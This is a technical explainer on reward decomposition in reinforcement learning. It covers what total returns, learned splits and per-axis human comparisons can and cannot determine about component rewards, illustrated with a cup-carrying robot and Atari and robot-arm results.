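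A clumsy run that delivers the cup in eight steps with one spill would determine the value of each component. Its return is 5.2, 4 less than the careful run's, and the two runs differ only in the spill, so a spill is worth −4. Comparing the clumsy run with the hurried run then gives −0.1 per step, so delivery must be worth 10. A well-trained robot rarely produces a clumsy run because it spills only when doing so saves time. Data from a good policy can therefore be less useful for separating components than data from a poor one.

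Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study this regression with one unknown reward for every pair of state and action. Their estimate is

$$\hat r=(D^\top D+\lambda I)^{-1}D^\top G,$$

where each row of $D$ counts how often a run visited each pair, $G$ lists the returns and $\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty. They prove a bound on the error $e=\hat r-r$, measured as

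$$\sqrt{e^\top(D^\top D+\lambda I)\,e}.$$

If an error cancels in every recorded run, $De=0$ and only the small term with $\lambda$ remains, so the bound does not guarantee that the error ever shrinks. The algorithms of Efroni and colleagues don't need such errors to shrink. They deliberately try policies whose returns are still uncertain, and their total shortfall compared with the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of runs, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per run therefore goes to zero, even if some individual rewards remain unknown.

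Other researchers want the per-step rewards because they make training easier. *RUDDER* (2018) defines a reward redistribution as any fixed procedure that spreads a return over the steps of a run while preserving the return or its expected value. Many different procedures fit this definition. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes methods that train a reward model with the return as the only supervision, and a simpler method that treats all steps as contributing equally. Equal shares would give each step of the hurried run +1.1, including the step where the robot spills the water.

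In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues make the stronger claim that returns, together with the states and actions, identify the per-step reward and the state variables that affect it. Their proof writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, adds up the features over each run and solves for the weights by ridge regression. But it does not require the summed features to be linearly independent, and the ridge penalty guarantees a unique solution even when they are not. With a very small penalty, ridge regression on the careful, hurried and reckless runs gives weights of about 0.04 for delivery, −0.27 for a spill and +1.14 for a step. These weights are unique and fit the returns almost perfectly, but they are wrong. The proof needs to assume that the summed features are linearly independent.

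The method can still be useful, and it outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. But even a perfect version would recover only the total reward at each step, without splitting it into components. An engineer who knows that the third step of the hurried run earned −4.1 still doesn't know how much of that was for spilling.

### What is uncertain about the total itself

Even the total reward is often not fully *identifiable*, that is, fixed by unlimited data of a given kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what several kinds of data leave open. Suppose someone knows the exact return of every trajectory that the agent could follow from its starting states. Apart from rewards for transitions the agent can never reach, the only remaining freedom is to add a *potential-based term*,

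$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero at the start and after the task ends.

For example, let $\Phi$ be 3 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot starts with an empty hand, this term equals 2.7 when it picks up the cup, −0.3 for each further step of holding it and −3 for the step that delivers it. The discounted sum is zero whether the robot delivers the cup quickly, slowly or never, so the term cannot be detected from any return.

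When only behavior is observed, the total reward is also undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for random actions. For any function $v$ of the state, they construct a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$. With 100 states and five actions, the policy fixes 400 numbers and the reward has 500, which leaves one free number per state. They also prove that observing policies for two different discount factors, or for sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

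Varying the discount factor or the environment does not separate the components. If one component rises and another falls by the same amount at each step, the total stays the same at every step, and therefore under every discount factor and in every environment. Observing the total under different known weights would help. If the total is $R_1+R_2$ in one data set and $R_1+2R_2$ in another, subtracting the first from the second gives $R_2$.

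### Which changes alter an explanation

Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. By this standard, the total is good enough for finding an optimal policy, whatever its components are. But someone reading reward bars needs to know how much each component's value differs between two actions.

Moving a potential-based term from one component to another leaves these differences alone. Add the term to component $i$, with $\Phi$ equal to zero after the task ends. As in the grasp reward described earlier, the added amounts cancel over time, except for the starting state's $-\Phi(s)$:

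$$Q_i'(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The shift is the same for every action, so it cancels in $Q_i'(s,a_1)-Q_i'(s,a_2)$. It also doesn't change a component's influence on a continuous action, because $\Phi(s)$ has zero gradient with respect to the action.

The reverse is true as well. If a change leaves every bar in every state the same under a fixed policy, it must have shifted $Q_i$ by some function of the state alone, which one can call $-\Phi(s)$. The average value of the next state then shifts by $-\Phi(s')$, and since an immediate reward is an action value minus the discounted value of the next state,

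$$R_i'(s,a)=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s).$$

So potential-based terms, averaged over the next state, are the only changes that are harmless for all bars.

In the cup robot example, let $\Phi$ be 5 until the task ends and 0 afterward. Add the resulting term to spill and subtract it from energy. The spill value falls from −3.24 to −8.24 on the hurried route and from 0 to −5 on the careful one. The energy values rise to 4.59 and 4.43, respectively. These values look wrong, because the careful robot never spills and using energy should not be rewarded. But the careful route is still better by 3.24 on spill and worse by 0.16 on energy.

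Now make a different offsetting change, adding 1 to spill and subtracting 1 from energy at every fast step. The hurried route has five fast steps, worth 4.10 after discounting, so its spill value rises to 0.86 and its energy value falls to −4.50. The careful route has no fast steps and keeps its old values. The bars for "careful minus hurried" become:

| Component | Original | Potential moved | 1 moved per fast step | Spill penalty moved to energy |
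|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.78 |
| Spill | +3.24 | +3.24 | −0.86 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.16 | −0.16 | +3.94 | +3.08 |
| **Margin** | **+1.30** | **+1.30** | **+1.30** | **+1.30** |

After the change at fast steps, the chart seems to show that the robot moves carefully to save energy and that avoiding spills is a reason to hurry. Both signs have reversed, although the total reward and the robot's behavior have not changed.

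Checking the signs of the components would catch this case, because spill is now +1 at a fast step without a spill, and a penalty should never be positive. The change in the last column passes this check. It moves the whole −4 from spill to energy at the step where the water is lost, so both components remain zero or negative everywhere. The energy bar still reverses, and the spill bar disappears.

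Restricting the inputs doesn't rule out the change at fast steps either. That change depends only on speed, which spill and energy share, so it is an example of the function $h(z)$ that the uniqueness result leaves free. In control tasks, most components depend on the action, so the action is part of $z$ and $h(z)$ can alter a comparison between actions. To remove this freedom, an engineer needs to know one component's value for at least one case at each speed, either from a fact such as "an empty cup can't spill" or from separate training labels for each component.

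## Learning a split from the total reward alone

An engineer who trains an agent on a game's score often has no labels for the score's parts and no fact, such as "an empty cup can't spill", to help separate them. Every split that adds up to the right total gives the same loss on that total, so training also needs a preference among splits. Three papers from 2019 and 2020 use different preferences. Grimm and Singh prefer components that an agent can collect separately. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* uses a method that encourages components whose best actions differ. In *RD2* (2020), Lin, Yang and colleagues prefer components that each depend on few inputs, with different inputs for different components. In all three, the designer chooses the number of components, and a person names them afterward.

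### Components an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh train a network that outputs a number $F_i(s)$ for each component. A softmax function turns these numbers into shares of the total:

$$R_i(s)=R(s)\,\frac{e^{F_i(s)}}{\sum_j e^{F_j(s)}}.$$

The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the components always add up to the total. Each component also has the same sign as the total, which rules out some natural splits. For example, when the cup robot arrives, its reward of 9.9 consists of +10 for delivery and −0.1 for energy, which positive shares can't produce.

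To score a split, let $U_i^{(j)}$ be the value of component $i$ under the policy that is best for component $j$. Training maximizes

$$J=\sum_i U_i^{(i)}-\sum_{i\neq j}U_i^{(j)},$$

averaged over starting states. The first sum is the *nontriviality* term, which is high when each policy collects a lot of its own component. The second is the *independence* term, which is high when policies also collect each other's components.

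Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a prize worth 1 at each end, and the episode ends when it takes one. Without discounting, three possible splits score as follows:

| Split | Own component | Other component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each prize to each component | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| Both prizes to one component | 1 + 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| One prize to each component | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |

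The middle row has a range because the policy for an empty component can do anything, including taking a prize.

The objective makes less sense for penalties. If one policy runs into another component's penalties, $U_i^{(j)}$ is negative, and subtracting it raises the score. Grimm and Singh avoided this problem in their Atari experiments by clipping all rewards to between 0 and 1.

The simplest test was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. The agent jumped to a random square whenever it reached a corner. With four components, the method assigned one to each corner. With three, the two top corners shared one, and with two, each component covered half of the grid. The method divides this task into as many parts as the designer requests, even though a person might describe it as having a single goal, reaching a corner.

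Some runs collapsed. One put all four corners into a single component, and another put three corners into one component and the fourth into a second, leaving the other two empty. If a component becomes zero before its policy has learned to collect anything, the policy has nothing to learn from and the component can stay at zero. Grimm and Singh made collapse much rarer by giving extra weight to components whose own policies collected little. They also trained every split four times and kept the run with the highest score. The score dropped in the collapsed runs, so it is a reasonable way to detect them, but a high score doesn't mean a person would recognize the components.

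The method also needs to reset the environment, because it estimates the score by running every policy for ten steps from the same starting state. A simulator can often return to an earlier state, but a physical robot can't reverse some changes, such as spilled water.

Grimm and Singh mapped where on the screen each component produced reward during 100,000 steps of random play in the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest. The components mostly covered separate regions, and rewards were rarely split between them. On a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for the whole reward going to one component, the averages were between 0.94 and 0.995.

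The objective encourages a split by region. Grimm and Singh prove that, for nonnegative rewards, if one policy collects more of its own component than another policy does, the two must differ in how often they visit some states. But in Seaquest, a submarine earns points for shooting sharks and rescuing divers, and a person would probably split the score by those events rather than by where on the screen they happen.

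### Pushing apart the favored actions

The method in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* doesn't need resets. It modifies Rainbow, a 2018 descendant of DQN that predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average. The modified agent predicts one distribution $\mathcal F_i$ per component and combines them by convolution,

$$\mathcal F=\mathcal F_1*\mathcal F_2*\dots*\mathcal F_N,$$

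which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. For example, if the divers will bring 0 or 1 with equal probability and the sharks 0 or 2, the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4.

A distribution contains more information than an average, but it doesn't determine the split, because one component with all four outcomes and another that is always zero would give the same total. The returns are also rarely independent. For example, a submarine that sinks can no longer collect either reward. A version that modeled this dependence performed worse, so the researchers kept the simpler one.

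Let $a_i$ be the action with the highest average return for component $i$ in state $x$. The loss is

$$L=D\big(\text{target}\,\|\,\mathcal F_{x,a}\big)-\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}D\big(\mathcal F_{x,a_i}\,\|\,\mathcal F_{x,a_j}\big),$$

where $D$ is the cross-entropy part of a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The first term trains the agent to predict the total return. The second lowers the loss when the actions favored by two components lead to different distributions of the total return. Two equal halves would favor the same action and gain nothing from this difference. However, the two prizes in the corridor wouldn't gain from it either, because going left and going right both lead to a total of 1.

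Agents with two or three components learned faster than Rainbow on six Atari games with several sources of reward. In Seaquest, the researchers recovered each component's reward from the change in its predicted return between steps. The first component's reward was highest when the submarine surfaced to deliver divers and refill its oxygen, and the second's was highest when the submarine shot sharks. When the researchers selected actions using only the first component, the submarine stayed near the surface. With only the second, it dived and attacked, and soon ran out of oxygen.

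The names "divers" and "sharks" fit these observations, but so do "surface" and "depth", because the submarine delivers divers at the surface. Settling which names are right requires a test that changes one of these things and not the other, rather than more videos of ordinary play.

### Few inputs, and different ones

Lin and colleagues choose a split without looking at policies at all. Their main example, Monster-Treasure, is a small grid where the agent gets +2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for colliding with a moving monster. Four of the splits in this table are bad, in their view, and the last is ideal:

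| Component 1 | Component 2 | Inputs for 1 | Inputs for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r/2$ | $r/2$ | Everything | Everything |
| $r$ | 0 | Everything | Nothing |
| $r+f(\text{agent})$ | $-f(\text{agent})$ | Everything | Agent |
| Monster + half of treasure | Half of treasure | Everything | Agent, treasure |
| Monster | Treasure | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure |

In the third row, $f$ is any function of the agent's position. In each bad split, component 1 uses every input that component 2 uses. Lin and colleagues therefore require each component to have some information that the others lack. Among the splits that meet this requirement, they choose the one whose components need the least information in total.

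This rule excludes the third split but not a similar one that adds $f(\text{agent})$ to the monster component and subtracts it from the treasure component. Each component then has the same inputs as in the ideal split, so the rule can't distinguish the two splits. Here $f$ is the shared function $h(z)$ that restricted inputs leave undetermined.

To apply the rule in a neural network, Lin and colleagues give each component a *mask*, which multiplies every input $l$ by a number $m_{i,l}$ between 0 and 1. The loss has three parts:

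$$L_{\text{sum}}=\Big(r-\sum_i g_i(\hat s_i,a)\Big)^2,$$

$$L_{\text{mini}}=\sum_i\log\sum_l m_{i,l},$$

$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_{i\neq j}\log\sum_l\max(0,\;m_{i,l}-m_{j,l}).$$

Here $\hat s_i$ is the masked input and $g_i$ is the reward head for component $i$. The first part makes the components add up to the total, the second pushes the mask values toward 0, and the third makes each component use inputs that the others don't. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the three. If every mask value is 0 or 1, all four bad splits make $L_{\text{div}}$ infinite, because component 2 has no input of its own and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

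Masks with values between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret, because the next layer can undo a value of 0.1 by multiplying the input by ten. In the ideal split, both components depend on the agent's position, but the trained mask values for position were much larger in one component than in the other. Lin and colleagues treat any value above zero as a sign that the component uses the input.

### When the monster is on the treasure

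After training on the total alone, the network made these predictions:

| Event | True treasure | True monster | Predicted treasure | Predicted monster | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0 | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 1.92 | −1.84 | 0.08 |

The total is zero both when nothing happens and when the agent reaches the treasure and hits the monster at the same time. The network still distinguishes the two cases and predicts 1.92 and −1.84 for the second case. Grimm and Singh's shares would give zero for both components in both cases, since any share of zero is zero.

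The network can separate the rewards because the agent sometimes finds the treasure without hitting the monster, and sometimes the reverse. The treasure alone adds 2 and the monster alone subtracts 2, so two components with the right inputs have to change by those amounts when both events happen together. The remaining errors nearly cancel, as in the top row, where the treasure prediction is 0.15 too low and the monster prediction is 0.13 too high, so training on the total barely corrects them.

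The inputs also made the task easier, because they were six numbers giving the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure. The researchers had already divided the world into objects that people name, so the network only had to learn which object mattered for which component.

For Atari games, Lin and colleagues applied the masks to features of the screen image. In UpNDown, a driving game, jumping on another car earns a reward of 2 and hitting a flag earns 3. In the clearest examples, one component predicted 1.98 of the 2 for a jump, and the other predicted 2.85 of the 3 for a flag.

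The split was less clean in Gopher, where filling a hole earns 0.15 and catching the gopher earns 0.8. Lin and colleagues describe one component as attending to the ground and predicting the reward for filling holes. In their examples, it predicts 0.11 or 0.12 for a filled hole but 0.21 or 0.24 for a caught gopher. It therefore responds about twice as strongly to catching the gopher as to filling a hole, which a saliency map alone would not show.

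An agent that used the learned components started more slowly but then learned faster than both Rainbow and the distributional method on the selected games. These gains are now mostly of historical interest because they are relative to agents from 2018 and 2019.

### Ten more runs of Monster-Treasure

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach. Its method, R-Mask, also learns masks from the total reward and penalizes large or overlapping ones. It further trains the network to ignore things a person has identified as irrelevant, such as the on-screen score.

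On Monster-Treasure, the researchers measured the distance between the learned masks and the ideal ones, counting a distance below 1 as effective. R-Mask averaged 1.91 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.13, while a related method that received the true components averaged 0.51. R-Mask's treasure component often still had some access to the monster's coordinates. The researchers also had to sort the masks by hand before averaging them, because the training doesn't determine which component represents the treasure. These results suggest that a clean split is hard to learn reliably even in a tiny world with named inputs, though they are not an exact replication of RD2 because R-Mask differs from it in several details.

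Lu and colleagues also give R-Mask's predictions for a state with the treasure to the agent's right and the monster to its left:

| Action | Treasure | Monster | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.288 | −0.290 | 1.998 |
| Left | 0.287 | −2.189 | −1.902 |
| Up | 0.312 | −0.295 | 0.017 |
| Down | 0.280 | −0.262 | 0.018 |

They consider these estimates accurate. The sums are nearly accurate, but the treasure component is about 0.28 too high for every action, and the monster component is too low by about the same amount. The rule about inputs can't exclude this kind of offsetting change.

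The offset can reverse an explanation once the rewards add up over time, even though it is nearly the same for all four actions. Suppose the same offset applies everywhere, the discount factor is 0.95 and the episode ends at the treasure. Taking the treasure now is worth 2.29 on the treasure component. Bumping into a wall first and then taking it is worth 0.28 + 0.95 × 2.29 = 2.46. On the monster component, the two options are worth −0.29 and −0.57.

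| Component | Take the treasure now, minus wait one step |
|---|---|
| Treasure | −0.17 |
| Monster | +0.28 |
| **Margin** | **+0.11** |

The agent correctly prefers to take the treasure now, but the bars show the monster as the reason for this preference and the treasure as a reason to wait.

A preference for small, separate masks still helps. In Gopher, when Lu and colleagues trained reward heads on the total without masks, the heads sometimes focused on a bird flying past. R-Mask focused on the gopher and the ground. When the agent earned both rewards at once, R-Mask predicted 0.83 and 0.20 for true values of 0.8 and 0.15. The researchers identified which component was which by checking after training.

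### Giving the method more than a total

Several later methods use additional information to choose a split. Sun and Shi (2026), in *LOD*, study teams in which every agent has its own reward. They look for a few hidden objectives that explain all of these rewards, by minimizing

$$\lVert r-\Gamma f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

Here $r$ contains the agents' rewards over time, $f$ contains the hidden objectives, and each row of $\Gamma$ contains one agent's weights on those objectives. The weights in each row are nonnegative and add up to 1.

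Several rewards are more informative than one, but the split can still be ambiguous. Suppose three robots weight "coverage" and "avoiding collisions" at 80/20, 50/50 and 20/80. The first and third robots' rewards would serve equally well as the two hidden objectives, and the robots' weights would then be 100/0, 50/50 and 0/100. The penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$ is lower for this second split, because blending two signals makes them smaller on average. Sun and Shi's method mostly learned faster or scored higher than a standard method, but they note that the best number of objectives depends on the task.

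Another option is to decide on at least one category in advance. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers a total reward from demonstrations and splits it into a task part and a residual. It uses task-related features to make the task part as close to the total as possible, and keeps the residual for use in other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo and Sinha, 2026), which deals with language-model agents rather than robots, divides the reward for a whole run among a fixed list of subtasks before using it to update the policy. A fixed list names the components from the start, but part of the reward can still be assigned to the wrong subtask.

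### Goals that always arrive together

The learned splits match human categories best when people's goals involve different objects and the agent reaches those objects at different times. This is true of the monster and the treasure, and mostly true of the flags and cars in UpNDown. When these conditions don't hold, a method can achieve its objective perfectly and still miss the distinction that people care about.

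Suppose a hospital robot carries a cup of water and a dose of medicine on one tray. It can deliver the tray to a patient in the left or right room, and then the episode ends. The water earns a reward of 6 and the medicine 4. People would regard these as different goals, since one patient might need only water and another only medicine, but the robot always delivers both together.

Grimm and Singh's objective gives the split into water and medicine a score of zero, because the two policies collect 6 + 4 of their own components and 4 + 6 of each other's, and the objective subtracts the second sum from the first. With a split into "left room" and "right room", each policy collects 10 of its own component and none of the other's, so the score is 20. The method would therefore choose the split by room, even if nobody cared which patient the robot visited.

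Nothing in the distributional method would lead it to split the reward into water and medicine either, because both components favor the same actions. RD2's masks could produce a more misleading result. If the inputs list the positions of the cup and the medicine separately, one component can use the cup's position and the other the medicine's. The masks would then look ideal, but the data wouldn't determine how much of the reward belongs to each component, as with the full cup and the heavy toolbox. Rewards of 9 and 1 would fit as well as 6 and 4, and a person might conclude that the robot values water nine times as much as medicine.

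Lu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in Ms. Pac-Man. R-Mask's masks for ghosts and for energy pills often looked alike, possibly because the agent can eat a ghost only after eating a pill. The rewards for pills and ghosts still add up to the score, although Lu and colleagues describe the similarity as a violation of additivity. The two rewards are hard to separate because one so often follows the other, even though a player can easily tell a pill from a ghost.

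## Training each component on its own labels

If people or a simulator provide a separate training signal for each reward component, a network does not have to infer the components from their total. It can learn to distinguish two components even if they always occur together.

The simplest signal is a number. Suppose a simulator reports −4 for spill and −0.1 for energy at the step where the cup robot loses water. Each reward head can then learn from its own error, with the loss

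$$\sum_i\big(R_i(s,a)-\hat R_i(s,a)\big)^2.$$

As in HRA, errors that cancel in the total don't cancel in this loss. If both heads are correct, adding 1 to the spill head's output and subtracting 1 from the energy head's leaves the total unchanged but raises the loss from 0 to 2. With enough data, this loss determines every component in every situation the labels cover.

People can rarely give such numbers. One person's 7 out of 10 for carefulness may be another person's 5, so researchers often show people two runs and ask which was more careful.

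### What comparisons determine

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each run $A$ a score $r_k(A)$ on axis $k$, and assumes that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ on that axis with probability

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(A)-r_k(B))}}.$$

Solving for the scores gives

$$\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}=r_k(A)-r_k(B).$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the preference. Suppose annotators compare the cup robot's careful run (eight steps, no spill) with its hurried run (five steps, one spill). If 95% of them call the hurried run faster, its speed score is higher by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If 90% call the careful run more careful, its carefulness score is higher by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

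Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every speed score changes nothing. The comparisons must also link all the runs, as the observed pairs did for cups and toolboxes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the scores are then unique once the analyst fixes their overall level. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect.

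The scale of the scores is arbitrary too. Let $u_k$ be what annotators really think of a run, and let $\tau_k$ measure how noisy their judgments are:

$$P_k(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_k(A)-u_k(B))/\tau_k}}.$$

Doubling both $u_k$ and $\tau_k$ leaves every probability the same. The usual method sets the noise to 1, so the head learns $u_k/\tau_k$ plus a constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons also determine neither the level nor the scale in a related model that estimates the noise as well. In the example, the speed difference may be larger than the carefulness difference because speed is easier to judge, so the larger difference doesn't show that speed matters more.

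If annotators never disagreed, the log-odds would be infinite and the comparisons would give only an order. They would show that two spills are worse than one, but not whether the second spill is as bad as the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks such noiseless preferences are never enough to find the optimal policies.

The unknown constant can also do harm if annotators compare short clips of equal length. On the energy axis, rewards of −0.1 and +1.9 per step predict the same answers, because the extra 2 per step adds the same amount to both clips. But with +1.9 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, standing still forever would give the cup robot a discounted return of 19, compared with 15.6 for the careful route, so the robot would never deliver the water.

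Comparisons of whole runs avoid this problem, but they don't determine how a component's score is spread over the steps of a run. If the scores are discounted returns and the comparisons link all possible runs, the result of Skalse and colleagues applies to each component separately, and the spread can vary only by potential-based terms, which don't affect reward bars. Each bar therefore keeps its sign, which learning from the total could reverse, and only its height relative to the other bars remains unknown.

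### Exchange rates between axes

An *exchange rate* is how much of one axis is worth giving up for a given amount of another. People who judge speed and carefulness separately never have to trade one off against the other, so their comparisons fit any positive weights. To find the weights, someone has to judge which run is better overall.

Suppose overall judgments also follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a total that is a weighted sum of the axis scores. Then

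$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=\sum_k\beta_k\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big),$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight of axis $k$ divided by the noise in the overall judgments. Each pair of runs gives one linear equation. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which combines several reward scores to match one person's preferences, shows that the equations determine every $\beta_k$ if the score differences are varied enough. There must be at least as many linearly independent pairs as there are axes. If the weights have to add up to 1, the noise can be separated from them as well.

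For the cup robot, two pairs are enough. The careful run and the clumsy run both take eight steps, but the clumsy one has a spill:

| Pair | Speed difference | Carefulness difference | Prefer careful run overall | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, clumsy | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Careful, hurried | −2.94 | 2.20 | 80% | 1.39 |

The top row gives a $\beta$ of 1 for carefulness. The bottom row then gives (2.20 − 1.39)/2.94 = 0.28 for speed, so one unit of carefulness is worth about 3.6 units of speed. If we had only one person's answer, and that person preferred the careful run to the hurried one, we could infer much less: that carefulness probably has at least 1.34 times the weight of speed.

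Even if annotators rate runs against fixed standards, people still have to decide how to trade one component off against another. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves, for language models, that how often each response passes two thresholds is enough to determine both the level and the scale of the scores. A robot's speed and carefulness could each have thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent", but people would still have to decide whether excellent speed makes up for barely acceptable carefulness, and some objectives have no exchange rate between them.

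### Freeform Preference Learning

Torne and colleagues built their robot-learning method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), on comparisons along separate axes. For each pair of runs, it adds up one Bradley-Terry loss per axis:

$$L=-\sum_k\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\text{winner}\,|\,l_k)-r(\text{loser}\,|\,l_k))}}.$$

Here $l_k$ is the name of the axis, such as "speed", and the winner and loser can differ between axes. In simulation, the reward network has one head per axis. For real robots, a single model handles all the axes. It takes camera images from the run and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", scores each sampled moment, and adds up the scores. Because the question names the axis in text, annotators can use different words for the same idea, such as "fast" and "efficient".

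Annotators can also call two runs equal on an axis, but Torne and colleagues drop these answers from the training data. This discards useful evidence. If two runs differ in speed but are equally hygienic, including the tie would train the hygiene score not to depend on speed.

The robot's policy learns by imitating recorded runs, both good and bad. Each run comes with a written list of its scores, such as "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1", and at test time an operator asks for high scores. Torne and colleagues first standardize the scores on each axis by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation across the recorded runs. This replaces the unknown constant and scale with a convention, so a score of 2 means two standard deviations above average. Standardizing does not determine how much of one score to give up for another. The operator decides that by choosing a target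 for every axis, and could ask for a combination that no recorded run comes close to. Torne and colleagues leave choosing the targets automatically to future work.

Experiments with the method covered four tasks on a real robot arm: setting a table, moving toast onto a plate, folding shorts and putting a cube into a chosen bowl. For the toast task, annotators named the axes themselves. They made 1,477 comparisons on 295 pairs of runs, using 41 names that fell into six topics. The policy used five axes: speed, smoothness, damage to the toast, hygiene and quality of plating.

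Two of the comparison methods used the same kind of policy but asked only which run was better overall. One of them had the same number of pairs as FPL, and the other had between 800 and 1,625 overall judgments per task, roughly matching FPL's number of labels on most tasks. A third method simply imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. Each method had 20 attempts per task:

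| Task | Pairs for FPL | FPL | Overall, same pairs | Overall, more pairs | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate the toast | 295 | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube into bowl | 250 | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| **Average** | | **75%** | **33%** | **34%** | **37%** |

FPL's average success rate is 38 percentage points above the next best. Training on overall preferences did no better than imitation on average, even with several times as many pairs. Overall preferences can be uninformative when each run has a different fault. In the toast example, one run may use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. Annotators who must pick the better run will disagree, and their choices don't show which fault they were reacting to.

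The cube task favors FPL by design, because FPL's axes include one for each bowl, while a single overall score cannot specify "the orange bowl". Without that task, FPL still averages 73%, compared with 40% for imitation.

In simulation, FPL's advantage depended on the task. When the robot had to put two objects into boxes in the correct order, FPL succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the better of the two overall-preference methods, a difference within the margin of error. In another task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the demonstrations contained fast runs only for the left-hand peg. FPL combined speed with the correct peg and took about 253 steps, while the overall-preference methods took 392 to 396.

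It is less clear whether the robot also benefits from keeping the scores separate after learning them. A version that averaged FPL's axis scores into one number succeeded only 18% of the time with the two objects, but it also trained its policy differently. The experiments therefore don't show how well an agent would do by maximizing a weighted sum of the learned components.

They also measure the robot's success rather than the accuracy of the labels. The most direct evidence about the labels is one recorded run of the table-setting task. The scores for the plates, cup and cutlery changed around the time the robot placed each item, but the overall reward jumped near the end, when the robot was not completing any major step.

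Extra labels add annotation time, but each took only about 54% as long to collect as an overall judgment, since annotators answer several questions about the same two videos. A pair with five labels would thus take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall judgment.

### Explanations as labels

An earlier method, *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while moving among three people. Participants watched two videos, chose the one they preferred overall, and could explain their choice in writing. GPT-4 matched each explanation to a fixed list of features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. It also noted whether the participant approved and whether the feature's value was high or low.

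The program then searched the preferred video for the matching part. For instance, if a participant liked how far the robot stayed from people, the program marked the moments when that distance was greatest. The reward model learned from the preferences as usual, with an extra term that raised the reward at moments people liked and lowered it at moments they disliked. An explanation shows what a preference was about, but the model still learns one reward with no separate components.

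With 20 participants and 400 comparisons in each group, the robot's reward leveled off just above 0.8 with explanations and around 0.6 without them. When Holk and colleagues used only the safety-related features, the robot stayed farther from people.

GPT-4 introduced errors of its own. Measured against a human reader, it identified features with 85.7% accuracy, approval with 77.1% and high or low values with 80%. About 11.5% of the features it reported were not in the explanation. These invented features train the reward on reasons nobody gave, whereas missing a feature only loses information, as Holk and colleagues point out.

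In a successor, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) treat the stated reason as a direction in the space where a network represents runs and text. They train the reward to depend on features along that direction and give less weight to the rest, so a reason such as "avoids collisions" can carry over to a new task. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when conditions change, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. Like *PREDILECT*, this method produces a single reward.

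### Names written by a language model

In a hand-written reward, a programmer chooses each component's name and writes the code that computes it. A language model can now generate both.

Eureka, which NVIDIA introduced in 2023, has a language model write reward code, trains an agent with it and gives the model a summary of the results. According to Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, this summary tracks the value of each component during training, so it can show, for example, that a "balance" term never improved. Eureka compares whole reward functions using a human-defined measure of success, which can identify rewards that train bad agents. If the agent performs well, however, this measure can't reveal that a component has a misleading name.

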